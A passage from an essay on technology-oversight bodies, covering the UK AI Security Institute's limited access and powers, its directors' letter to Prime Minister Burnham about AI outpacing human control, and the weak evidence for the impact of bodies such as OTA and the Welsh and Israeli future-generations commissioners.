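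AISI tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, but it relies on voluntary agreements with developers. Reports emerged in September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. That month, AISI said Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to its Mythos 5.1 model. By October, AISI was again testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, attributed this to conversations with the Americans, but conceded that a country relying on another's technology can't assume it will always have access.

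In October Narayan also announced plans for stronger protections against AI threats. According to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objected that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. The clause proposed for the cyber security bill would give the government inspection powers, but until Parliament passes it, AISI can't force a company to hand over a model or stop a release.

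AISI has nevertheless influenced the prime minister, Andy Burnham. At the end of November its directors wrote to him that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they stressed their uncertainty. They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham quoted the letter to Parliament and promised to seek an international agreement on AI in 2027, when Britain leads the G20.

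AI had seemed a largely peripheral issue for Burnham when he took office in July, according to a *Financial Times* analysis quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. The cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions came just before his warning, so the letter was probably not the only reason he changed his mind. 10 Downing Street said that he had asked AISI to publish the letter. A prime minister who disliked its conclusions could have kept it private.

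AISI can therefore alert the government to a risk but has no power to make the government prioritize it. Committee chairs in Congress could ask OTA for a study that the president did not want, whereas AISI answers to ministers, even when its findings might reflect badly on their policies. Opposition parties can use what AISI publishes, but they can't rely on it to challenge the government on their behalf.

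### Who writes the success stories

Much of the evidence about these bodies comes from the bodies themselves or their supporters. Israel's commission said it had the authority to initiate bills, but the law's list of the commissioner's functions, printed in the same document, mentions opinions, reports and advice but not this authority. On Wales, Price's *A decade of safeguarding tomorrow* lists the commissioner's achievements alongside an estimate that the arts bring at least £588 million a year in health and productivity benefits. Even if that estimate is right, it does not measure the value of the commissioner's work.

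A fact sheet from the Foundation for American Innovation credits OTA's warnings about the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, a federal body that subsidised alternatives to oil, with saving at least $60 billion. If OTA deserved 1 per cent of the credit, its share would be $600 million, more than Congress gave it in its entire existence. But falling oil prices and the Reagan administration's hostility also helped to end the corporation, and the fact sheet does not show how much difference OTA made. The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized?* claims only that OTA's reports "occasionally" had a clear, identifiable impact.

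Independent reviewers also have trouble establishing cause and effect. Several witnesses told the Senedd committee that they could not definitively link particular decisions to the Act, and the Auditor General thought it would be difficult, if not impossible, to judge its value for money. Israel's records might allow a better test, because the law required a summary of each of the commissioner's opinions to accompany the bill. A researcher could compare the bills before and after he commented to see how often legislators made the changes he wanted. This would miss the bargains he made in private, where he may have had the most influence.
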